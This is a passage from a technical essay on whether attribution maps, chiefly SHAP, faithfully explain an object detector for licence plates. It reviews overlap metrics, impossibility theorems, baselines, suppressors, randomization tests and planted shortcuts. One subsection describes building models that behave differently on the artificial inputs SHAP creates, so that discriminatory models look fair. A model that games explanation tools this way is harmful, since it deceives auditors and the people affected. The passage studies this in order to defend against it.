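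The interaction can also be negative, when two patches carry the same information. Suppose the characters on a plate would give a score of 0.8 on their own, the border would also give 0.8, and the two together would still give 0.8. Each gets a Shapley value of 0.4, and the interaction is −0.8. The map would show two moderately important regions, but covering either one alone would not change the score. A plate could get a modest value for the same reason if the rest of the car were also enough for a detection.

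VX-CODE chooses each new patch in combination with the patches already visible, so it favors patches that work well together over redundant ones. This avoids calculating interactions for every pair, which would take too long. VX-CODE can also start from the full photograph and remove whatever lowers the score most. Adding and removing patches can give different maps of the same detection. For one surfboard, adding patches highlighted the board and the sea around it, while removing them highlighted only the board. Adding patches is meant to find a small set of regions that is enough for the detection, while removing them is meant to find regions the detection can't do without, so a sentence like "the detector focuses on the plate" could mean either.

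If the target box takes up a fifth of the image or less, VX-CODE considers only patches centered inside the box or within a margin around it. The margin is one-seventh of the image's width or height, or about 91 pixels in a 640-by-640 photograph. Most plates are small enough for this rule to apply, so the map cannot attribute the detection to anything farther away. Kuroki and Yamasaki criticize an earlier method for a similar restriction because it excludes distant clues before the analysis begins.

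### Scoring a map by its overlap with the box

Two versions of the overlap test are common for detector maps. In the "pointing game", a map counts as a hit if its highest value is inside the hand-drawn box or outline. The "energy-based" version measures the share of the map's total value that is inside that box or outline.

These two measures can disagree sharply. Yamauchi and colleagues applied both to maps of 1,000 detections. D-RISE's highest value was inside the box 89% of the time, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM, but only 13% of D-RISE's total value was inside, less than Grad-CAM's 19%. This is probably because D-RISE adds up masks that cover the whole image, so every region gets some positive value and the background's total is large.

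Both measure plausibility, because they compare a map with where a person thinks the object is. Neither involves changing the photograph and rerunning the detector. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that such measures assume the model uses only the object, not its context. Yamauchi's team likewise states that these measures assess how well a map locates the object, not how faithful the map is.

A detector that the same team deliberately biased shows why overlap can mislead. They placed a square marker just outside the upper right corner of the object's box in about 70% of the training images. Objects in the remaining images had no marker or label, so the detector learned to treat unmarked objects as background. Its mAP@0.5 was 83% on test images with markers and 35% on images without them. A map of this detector that stayed entirely inside the box would have a perfect overlap score but would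 omit the marker, one of the main things the detector depends on. VX-CODE highlighted both the object and the marker, while D-RISE tended to highlight only the marker.

The check Laskowski and Sadkowski proposed is a pointing game that uses segments instead of pixels. It would have been worth running because it would have replaced an impression with a number. But that number would have measured only where the maps point, and a high value would not have shown that they point there for the right reason.

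### Acting on a map

*Enhancing Safety and Reliability of Object Detection in Aerial Imagery*, Ben Hassine's 2024–2025 graduation project with the German Aerospace Center (DLR), went further in this respect. Ben Hassine trained a YOLOv11 detector on aerial photographs containing 215,986 labeled vehicles. The detector reached an mAP@0.5 of about 0.78, well below the plate detector's 0.988.

Maps from D-RISE and two other masking methods mainly highlighted the vehicles' roofs and shadows, and sometimes their surroundings. The maps of false detections also highlighted shadows, along with white surfaces that resembled truck roofs. A shadow is a sensible clue to a small car seen from directly above, but it lies beside the car. If the hand-drawn box left the shadow out, the map would get a lower overlap score for highlighting it.

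Ben Hassine then used some of the maps to choose which parts of a photograph to cover. In one photograph, the detector had missed a car, and D-RISE gave a strongly negative value to a building in front of it. With the building blacked out, the detector found the car with a confidence of 0.51, about twice the cutoff of 0.25. In another photograph, the map gave a negative value to the back of a long truck. Covering that part led the detector to draw a smaller box with much higher confidence.

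Both results agree with the maps. Ben Hassine explains the missed car by saying that the detector had rarely seen vehicles next to such buildings in training. But a black area beside a car also looks like a shadow, and the maps had already marked shadows as one of the detector's main clues. Covering the building in black may have helped as much by adding a shadow as by removing the building. Covering it in gray, or placing a black rectangle of the same size on another side of the car, would have helped to separate these explanations. Laskowski and Sadkowski used a random patch as a similar control for their attack, but they did not run such a test on the segments that their maps highlighted.

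## What can be inferred from a correct Shapley value?

More masks and photographs would remove some doubts about the Warsaw maps. Other doubts would persist even if an analyst knew the exact Shapley value of every segment, because detectors that use the car in different ways can have identical values.

Detector A from the earlier example and another invented detector, C, illustrate this. The table omits the background because it has no effect on either detector.

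| | Detector A | Detector C |
|---|---|---|
| Score with nothing visible | 0 | 0 |
| Score with the plate only | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Score with the car only | 0 | 0.2 |
| Score with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of the plate | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Shapley value of the car | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Detectors A and C have the same map but use the car differently. For C, the plate always adds 0.7 and the car always adds 0.2, whichever appears first. For A, the car adds 0.4 if the plate is already visible and nothing if it isn't. So the car is evidence on its own for C, but for A it counts only alongside the plate. Covering the plate lowers A's score to 0 and C's to 0.2, so with a cutoff of 0.1, only C would still report a plate.

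Many other detectors would produce this same map. With two segments and a score of 0 for the covered image, the plate's value is half of 0.9 + v(plate) − v(car). A value of 0.7 therefore means only that the plate alone scores 0.5 more than the car alone. Since scores run from 0 to 1, the car alone could score anything from 0 to 0.5, and covering the plate in the intact photograph could lower the score by anything from 0.4 to 0.9.

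Shapley values can still answer one version of the question of whether the plate matters more than the context. If the analyst puts the whole context into one segment, the plate gets a higher value than the context exactly when the detector scores the plate alone higher than the context alone.

With more segments, the map leaves far more scores undetermined. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that the SHAP values of d features, together with the model's output, give d equations for 2ᵈ − 1 unknown scores. Twelve segments would give 12 equations for 4,095 unknowns.

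A segment can also have a Shapley value of zero and still affect the score. Suppose a tow bar alone scores 0.3, because it suggests the back of a car, and the rest of the photograph alone scores 0.6. Together they score only 0.3, because the bar's outline interferes with the plate's. Uncovering the tow bar adds 0.3 in one order and subtracts 0.3 in the other, so its Shapley value is 0. It would look irrelevant on the map, but covering it would double the score to 0.6. If an exact value isn't zero, however, uncovering the segment must change the score for at least one mask.

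*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents functions in which a relevant feature has an exact Shapley value of 0 and an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs. In these papers, a feature is relevant if it appears in at least one rule that explains the output and has no unnecessary conditions. Ranking segments by Shapley value is therefore an unreliable way to find which ones settle the detector's answer, though an analyst who only wants average contributions doesn't have to accept this definition of relevance.

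### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can learn about a model from attributions alone. The user wants to know how the output changes when one feature changes slightly from its current value and the others stay fixed, for instance whether making the plate slightly brighter would change the score.

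They treat this as a choice between two hypotheses, such as "the score stays flat" (the null hypothesis) and "the score rises" (the alternative). Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the null hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the alternative is true. Each is calculated for the model that makes it lowest.

The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

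- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP has both. For such methods, under two assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

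A user who ignores the attributions and rejects the null hypothesis at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which is the best the theorem allows.

The first assumption is that the feature can vary within some interval around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside that interval. A black or gray baseline usually does. The second is that the family of possible models includes ones that behave in either of the two ways inside the interval and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

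The proof changes the model only at inputs that the attribution doesn't depend on. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, the plate's brightness is 0.8, and the baseline is 0.5. One detector's score is 0.9 for every brightness from 0.7 to 0.9. Another detector's score rises from 0.8 to 1.0 over the same range and is 0.9 at the plate's brightness. If both scores are 0.2 at the baseline, brightness gets an attribution of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 in both detectors, although only the second responds to small changes in brightness around the plate's value.

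Conversely, raising the first detector's score at the baseline from 0.2 to 0.9 reduces the attribution to 0 without changing the detector's scores near the plate's actual brightness. Bilodeau and colleagues show that this construction works for any pair of behaviors near the input and any attribution. Linearity lets them treat one feature on its own, and completeness makes that feature's attribution depend on the score at the distant baseline.

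Shapley values can mislead in this way even for a very simple model. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At x = 1 the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so x has a Shapley value of +2. Someone who wants a higher output might take this as a reason to increase x, but the output is already at its maximum.

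A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often such errors happen, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated their average frequency for models of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a bell curve. Under their conditions, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time.

### Testing the theorem on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then looked for the same failure in networks trained on real data. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and wine origin, and three image datasets of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. For each dataset they trained ten networks and computed attributions for 20 test examples.

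They set two tasks, which were to tell whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each example, shifted one feature by up to 10% of its range, and ran the networks on the copies.

SHAP performed about as well as random guessing in almost all of these tests. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the example, such as gradients, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On the images, every method was comparable to guessing.

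However, the image results are weak evidence about the plate map. Bilodeau and colleagues counted each pixel as a feature but approximated SHAP by covering groups of pixels, so they were testing whether a group's value could predict the effect of slightly changing one pixel. Whether the plate matters is an easier question for an analyst to answer.

Their alternative to attribution is to change the feature and run the model again. They give a formula for a test that tries n random values near the present one. It never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

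$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Here ε is the smallest change in output that counts, δ is how far the feature may move, and L is a limit on how fast the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires roughly 20,000 queries. At the speed that Petsiuk and colleagues reported for D-RISE, 20,000 queries would take less than five minutes per photograph.

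The analyst can answer the simplest question about the plate with a single query, by covering the plate in the otherwise intact photograph and reading off the new score. This would have distinguished detector A from detector C.

### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem, as Bilodeau and colleagues state it, does not cover segment maps, because it concerns features that vary gradually. They write that the proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values, but a segment has only two states, visible and hidden. SHAP on segments also measures a different quantity, the average effect of uncovering a region, and an exact calculation gives that average correctly. The theorem is a reason not to use that number to predict what would happen if the plate were a little dirtier or brighter.

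A defender of attribution maps can also object that training doesn't select for the worst-case model. Real detectors may behave more regularly than the ones in the proof, and an analyst who knew this could infer more from a map.

Günther and colleagues give a precise definition of an "informative" explanation. They start with all the models that an analyst considers possible, keep those that give the observed prediction, and then keep only those that also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step leaves a less flexible set of models. They measure flexibility by how well the models can fit random labels.

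By this standard, SHAP is informative about decision trees of limited depth but not about trees of unlimited depth. A SHAP value depends on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A deep enough tree can match that average and those outputs and still fit any finite sample of other points, but a shallow tree has too few branches to do this.

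Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of complex models need extra information, such as a guarantee that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable for nearby inputs. This standard is demanding because an explanation must narrow down the model's behavior in general to meet it. But an analyst may only want to know about one photograph and one way of masking it.

In that case, the analyst can publish the scores themselves. Computing all the scores for ten segments would take about 14 seconds at D-RISE's speed. The full table contains all the information in the Shapley values and also shows which segments affect the score only in combination. A table for twenty segments would be far too long to read, but the analyst could still report four scores beside the map: for the intact image, the plate alone, the context alone, and the fully covered image. Even a full table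 would describe only one division into segments and one baseline.

### The baseline changes the question

Suppose a detector ignores characters and gives a score of 0.9 to any white rectangle of the right size that stands out from its surroundings. An analyst makes two attribution maps of its detection of a white plate on a dark car, one with a gray baseline and one with a white baseline.

| | Gray baseline | White baseline |
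|---|---|---|
| Score with nothing visible | 0 | 0 |
| Score with the plate only | 0.9 | 0 |
| Score with the car only | 0 | 0.9 |
| Score with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of the plate | 0.9 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the car | 0 | 0.9 |

With the white baseline, the plate shown alone disappears into a white image. When only the car is shown, the white fill leaves a white rectangle where the plate was. Both maps are exact, although one gives the plate all the credit and the other gives it none. They are more useful together than either is alone, because they show that the detector needs the rectangle's contrast with the car, not the characters.

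In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that such choices undermine the claim that the Shapley value is unique. They recommend stating one baseline openly and prove that, once the baseline is fixed, only one method meets an extended list of requirements.

They also treat choosing a baseline as a way of choosing the question. To explain a refused loan, for example, an analyst could use a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that only things the applicant can change receive credit. A comparable baseline for the plate would be the same photograph with a blank plate. Everything outside the plate would then get zero, and the plate's value would measure the effect of its characters.

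They also found an error in Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof. Lundberg and Lee claimed that local accuracy, missingness and consistency are enough to determine the Shapley values, without a separate symmetry requirement. But a method that always uncovers the segments in one fixed order also satisfies all three, and only symmetry rules it out. For detector A, uncovering the plate first would give the plate 0.5 and the car 0.4, instead of their Shapley values of 0.7 and 0.2.

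### Filling the gap to match the photograph

Filling hidden segments with a flat color ignores the segments that remain visible, while Lundberg and Lee's original definition fills the hidden segments to match the visible ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods give the same scores only when the features are statistically independent. Features in street scenes aren't independent, so the scores differ.

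*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with two features that are always equal. To adapt the example to cars, suppose that half of all photographs show a plate with a lamp above it and the other half show neither. A detector outputs 1 if there is a plate and ignores the lamp. Its average output is 0.5, so for a photograph with a plate, the Shapley values of the plate and the lamp must add up to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

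With independent filling, the plate gets 0.5 and the lamp gets 0. With matching filling, the lamp alone is enough to be sure there is a plate, so each gets 0.25, even though the lamp played no part in the decision.

Janzing and colleagues argue that independent filling is right on causal grounds. They distinguish objects in the world from the numbers that enter the program. Only those numbers cause the program's output, whatever causes plates and lamps to appear together on cars. To learn what the inputs do, an analyst should therefore set some of them and draw the others from their usual distribution.

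They also compared the two approaches on linear models, and independent filling gave smaller errors. But they measured error against the contributions implied by the model's coefficients, which independent filling returns by design, so the experiment illustrates their argument more than it tests it.

The problem also appears with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records from 442 people with diabetes, and the model used only three of the ten available measurements. Matching filling still gave credit to the other seven, while a fixed baseline gave them zero.

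Literal matching fails for photographs. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if no other training example shares any feature value with the input, every feature gets the same attribution. Two photographs almost never contain an identical segment, so a search for matches would return only the original photograph, and all its segments would get equal credit regardless of what the detector did.

An analyst would therefore need an image-generating model to fill in the hidden parts of the image plausibly, and the map would depend on that model as well. If only the car were visible, the generator would probably draw a new plate in the usual place, and the detector would find it. The real plate might get little credit even if the detector relied on nothing else.

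Kumar and colleagues call the choice between matching and independent filling a "catch-22". Matching filling may suit questions about information. They give the example of a model that never sees a protected attribute but uses a close substitute for it, as in redlining, where lenders discriminate by neighborhood. An auditor may want the protected attribute to receive credit. Independent filling is better suited to asking whether the detector causally uses the plate, but it forces the detector to process images unlike those it learned from.

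They also show that, with matching filling, adding an exact copy of a feature changes the values of the others. Dividing an image differently can have a similar effect with any baseline. Suppose an analyst divides detector A's car into two halves, leaving the detector and the photograph unchanged. The plate's value, 0.7 before the division, rises to 0.77 if either half is enough to add the full 0.4 to the plate's score, and falls to 0.63 if the detector needs both halves.

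### Regions that help without predicting anything

Some regions receive the correct credit but are easy to misinterpret. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, discuss suppressor variables, which carry no information about the right answer but help a model correct another feature. The paper suggests that lighting and weather could be suppressor variables in images.

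Their simplest example has a feature x₁ = y − x₂, where y is the right answer and x₂ is unrelated to it. The best model adds the two features to recover y exactly. Suppose x₁ is the signal from the plate, weakened by shadow, and x₂ is the depth of the shadow, which the detector reads from the bumper. If y = 1 and the shadow is 0.3, the plate's signal is 0.7, and the detector adds 0.3 to correct it. With a baseline of zero for both features, the Shapley values are 0.7 for the plate and 0.3 for the bumper.

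The bumper affects the output, because painting over it would lower the score from 1 to 0.7. But its shade doesn't help predict whether a car has a plate. A deeper shadow on the actual car wouldn't change the score either, because the plate's signal would fall by as much as the correction rose.

So a highlighted bumper may be a suppressor rather than a shortcut. A suppressor doesn't predict the label even in the training data, but training the detector to ignore the bumper might make detection worse in shade. Looking only at the highest values doesn't solve the problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes linear models in which the suppressor's weight is more than twice the informative feature's.

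*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) shows that suppression can even make a harmless feature look protective. In its example, doctors test a patient for diabetes by measuring blood glucose after breakfast. Apart from random variation, glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes. The formula predicts 125 for a healthy patient who ate 100 units. For a patient who ate only 20 units, it predicts 93 if healthy and 133 if diabetic, so a reading of 125 would point to diabetes.

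Carbohydrates therefore get negative Shapley values when patients eat a lot, as if a large breakfast lowered the risk of diabetes. Martin and Haufe remove this effect by treating the other features as interventions instead of observations, and carbohydrates then get no credit. But their method requires a diagram of what causes what. Their Shapley values also describe how features relate to a disease, whereas a plate map describes a detector. The 0.3 in the shadow example is correct for the narrower question of whether the detector uses the bumper's pixels.

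### Models built to mislead SHAP

A dishonest developer can exploit SHAP because it mostly runs a model on artificial inputs. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated the attack. As Kumar and colleagues describe it, the models discriminated on a protected feature when given realistic data but behaved differently on the unrealistic combinations that KernelSHAP creates. The resulting explanations made the models look fair.

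Suppose a detector uses only the bumper to find plates in ordinary photographs, but uses only the plate whenever it detects a flat gray patch. It scores 0.9 on the intact photograph, 0.9 with the car grayed out, 0 with the plate grayed out, and 0 with both grayed out. The Shapley values are therefore 0.9 for the plate and 0 for the car. These values are exact, but they assign the whole score to the plate, which the detector doesn't use in ordinary photographs.

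Publishing the full table of scores wouldn't show how this detector decides, because every row except the one for the intact photograph comes from a masked image. An analyst would have to change the photograph in ways the detector couldn't detect as masking, such as replacing the plate with a realistic stretch of bare bumper.

A model can behave differently on masked images without anyone intending it, and there is no sign that anyone built the Warsaw detector to deceive. Günther and colleagues give an example in which two features are always equal in real data. The model's outputs for impossible inputs, where the features differ, affect the SHAP values but none of its real predictions. Training on real data doesn't directly constrain those outputs. Similarly, training on ordinary street photographs doesn't determine how a detector responds to a car with a gray rectangle in place of its plate.

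## Does the map change when the detector has learned something different?

What a network has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If a map describes what a plate detector has learned, changing the weights enough should change the map, even when the photograph stays the same. Laskowski and Sadkowski changed the photograph and kept the same detector, so their comparisons can't be used to test this.

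A map that stays the same whatever the network has learned can't show what the network has learned, but a map that changes may still be wrong. For example, a program could use the weights only to seed a random-number generator and color the photograph with the results. It would produce a different map for every network, but none of the maps would show how the network decides.

The program that paints every predicted box red could also pass a crude version of the test. A detector with random weights would be very unlikely to draw a box around the plate, so the red would disappear from the plate. A harder test would use two detectors that draw the same box for different reasons. The program would fail that test because it would paint the same map for both.

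### Destroying what a network has learned

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two randomization tests for image classifiers. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back toward the image, and made a new map at each stage. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a classifier of everyday photographs. They also ran this test by randomizing only one layer at a time.

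The second test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the maps of two networks, one trained on the true labels and the other trained on shuffled labels until it reproduced more than 95% of them. The network trained on shuffled labels can only memorize its training images, and it does no better than chance on new ones.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same maps with random weights as with trained ones. Its maps changed with shuffled labels but still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence.

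The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the maps were compared. This method adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after several stages of randomization, but the signs were scrambled almost at once, so the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero. The multiplication explains both results, because multiplying a picture of a bird by random numbers scrambles the signs but leaves the outline visible.

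Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Some of the maps looked very similar to it. A license plate has dark characters on a pale background, so it has many edges. A mapping method that worked like an edge filter would therefore highlight the plate for any detector, even one that ignored the plate.

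They did not test SHAP. If SHAP gets its values by masking, it should pass the random-weights test easily, because it uses only the detector's scores. With random weights, the detector would probably draw no box near the target, so every score and every Shapley value would be zero. Laskowski and Sadkowski saw such blank maps when their attack prevented detection. A blank map differs from the original, but this would only confirm that SHAP needs a working detector.

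### Were the tasks to blame?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images may have caused some of the failures. MNIST, one of the 2018 datasets, contains handwritten digits on a blank background. Even a random network can respond to the strokes, so a map of it might reasonably highlight the digit, as a correct map of a trained network would. The two maps could therefore match even if the mapping method works correctly.

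In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use to compare the maps. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks for which the correct map of a trained network should look different from a map of a random one:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whether an image was complete.
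- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition.
- They placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair by whichever object belonged to a particular group of five classes.

On these tasks, both Guided Backprop's maps and the plain gradient maps differed clearly between trained and random networks. In the espresso example, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the random network's map highlighted both photographs.

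So Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned, but that doesn't make it informative about ordinary photographs, for which the 2018 maps hardly changed. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that the randomization test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. Once both methods pass, the test gives no reason to prefer either.

Photographs of cars have the same problem as MNIST. The plate is usually the most sharply defined rectangle in the picture, and it is also the object the detector should find. If the maps for a detector with random weights and a trained detector both highlighted the plate, we couldn't tell whether the attribution method was ignoring the weights or both networks were responding to the plate.

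### Randomizing an object detector

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended both tests to detectors. They used Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and EfficientDet-D0, all trained on COCO. They made maps with Guided Backprop, Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of each, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. The methods again did not include SHAP, and the detectors did not include YOLO.

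They explained the class score and each coordinate of the box separately, whereas the Warsaw maps combine confidence and position in one score.

For the random-weights test, maps for 15 images were judged by eye on six criteria. A method lost a point if the random network's map looked like the output of an edge detector, highlighted only the target object, or contained artifacts such as a checkerboard. It gained a point if that map spread over several objects, had a different texture from the original map, or had a different range of values. The opposite result on any criterion earned the opposite score. Each method that met at least one criterion received an extra point, so the highest possible score was 7.

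| Detector | Guided Backprop | Smoothed Guided Backprop | Integrated Gradients | Smoothed Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the mapping method. The table supports this overall, although the method also made a large difference for Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN's Guided Backprop maps kept a checkerboard pattern as the weights became random.

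Guided Backprop got a perfect score on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs, the steps that turn negative numbers into zero. Guided Backprop differs from plain gradients only in how it treats ReLUs, so without them the two methods are the same, and plain gradients had already passed in 2018. An analyst therefore can't assume that a method will behave on a plate detector as it did on another network.

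The shuffled-labels test used an SSD detector trained on sonar images of marine debris. The objects had random class labels, the positions of their boxes had added noise, and training continued until the detector reached a mAP@0.5 of 80% on this corrupted training set. All the methods gave different maps for this detector and a properly trained one, though for some objects only the maps' strength and texture changed.

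In each of three printed pairs of maps, the highest value in one map was more than ten trillion times the highest value in the other. This difference in strength is easy to miss because the software rescales every map to run from 0 to 1 before coloring it. A SHAP map also needs its scale printed beside it, because without one, sampling noise around zero could look like strong attributions.

The study is small, and Padmanabhan and colleagues scored the maps by eye, a practice the 2018 tests showed to be unreliable. They also conclude that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests, but the label test they describe used SSD. Their work is good evidence that results for one detector may not carry over to another, but weaker evidence about which detectors have trustworthy maps.

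### Planting a shortcut

Randomization shows whether a map changes, but nobody knows what the correct map of a random network looks like. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a network to depend on something they have chosen. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, training classifiers to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognize ten breeds of dog.

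The researchers planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a tag with a hospital's initials, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on images of children who had not reached puberty.

Next, they checked that the networks relied on the signal. They added it to images that a network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the planted class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% switched. A "normal" network had to stay below 10% for every class and all three signals. The check doesn't use the maps, so its result provides an independent way to judge them.

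They measured the similarity between maps with SSIM, an index of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three main comparisons:

- **Known signal:** They compared a spurious network's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high value is good.
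- **False alarm:** They compared a normal network's map of a tagged image with the same ideal map. A high value is bad, because this network ignores the tag.
- **Unknown signal:** They compared the two networks' maps of an image without a tag. A high value means that an analyst who has only untagged images would see nothing wrong.

The table gives the first two measures for the hospital tag.

| Method | Hands, spurious network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, spurious network | Dogs, normal network |
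|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the hand X-rays, every method highlighted the tag more clearly for the networks that used it. But the normal networks' maps also resembled the ideal map, with values of 0.46 to 0.61. On the dog photographs, the difference between the two kinds of network nearly disappeared, and with plain gradients it reversed. An analyst normally has one network and one map, and a highlighted tag on that map could come from either kind of network.

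The blur was much harder to find. On the hand X-rays, the known-signal measure was only 0.13 to 0.21, although the networks depended on the blur as strongly as others did on the tag. A plate detector could depend on how sharp cars look in the camera's images at a typical distance. A map could then color the right region without showing that the detector relied on sharpness.

For images without the tag, the two networks' maps of hands had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with Guided Backprop. The lower values mean that the maps differed, but the maps of two normal networks might differ just as much if their training started from different random weights. No map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps did not reveal an unknown shortcut. They advise anyone who suspects a visible shortcut to map images that contain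 it, for the output that it favors.

SHAP was not among their four methods. They chose the methods that had ranked highest for planted correlations in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020). That earlier paper applied KernelSHAP and other methods to networks with deliberate faults, so KernelSHAP seems to have done less well in that test than the methods in the table.

### Could people spot it?

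The same team asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). Thirty of the participants were machine-learning researchers, 21 were practitioners and 52 had no familiarity with machine learning. The team told only a randomly chosen group of participants about possible spurious signals.

Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, which average the gradients of noisy copies of an image. Others saw either the results of TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects a class, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only the classifier's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

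| What people saw | Normal classifier, not warned | Normal classifier, warned | Spurious classifier, not warned | Spurious classifier, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who saw the maps rated the spurious classifier one point below the normal one, while people who saw only predictions did not rate it lower. But with the maps, their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, so they were undecided about a classifier they should have rejected. A warning didn't help them. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rated it below the midpoint, and TCAV works only if someone has already thought of the concept to test.

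Many of the participants were novices. An engineer who knows a plate detector's training photographs might do better, but would also have stronger expectations about what the map should show, and a highlighted plate would meet them.

### Information that people don't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asked whether the maps contain evidence of a shortcut that people fail to notice. They trained 200 classifiers on computer-generated images of simple shapes, 100 with a planted shortcut and 100 without. The shortcut was a small square, a stripe, or noise covering the whole image.

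They then trained another network to predict from a map which kind of classifier it came from. They used the maps of 70 classifiers of each kind for training and the maps of the other 30 of each kind for testing. The network's accuracy on the test maps is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would score 0.5.

With Integrated Gradients, the score was between 0.72 and 0.83 on flat shapes and between 0.99 and 1.00 on three-dimensional ones. For the three-dimensional shapes, the judge was at least 98% accurate even on images from other classes that did not contain the planted signal. A person looking at those maps would see nothing unusual. Learning a shortcut apparently affects a network's behavior throughout, and some of the effects show up in the maps.

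This is the best evidence that a map can contain information about an unknown shortcut, but the shortcut was not entirely unknown here, because the judge had trained on maps from 70 classifiers that used it. An engineer with one plate detector has no such collection and would have to guess the shortcut before building one. The experiment also used much simpler images than street photographs.

Cardozo and colleagues also found a problem with the 2022 similarity measures. In a test with artificial heatmaps, pure noise scored 0.965 out of a possible 1 on the known-signal measure, whereas the 2022 team had estimated that two unrelated natural images would score below 0.005. SSIM evidently depends heavily on the kind of images compared, so a value such as 0.65 means little on its own. The gap between spurious and normal networks in the same experiment is better evidence.

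### Shortcuts that maps have found

Attribution maps have also exposed shortcuts that nobody had planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs. They were a deep network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarizes small local patterns in the image. The two were about equally good at recognizing horses, with average precisions of 82% and 80%.

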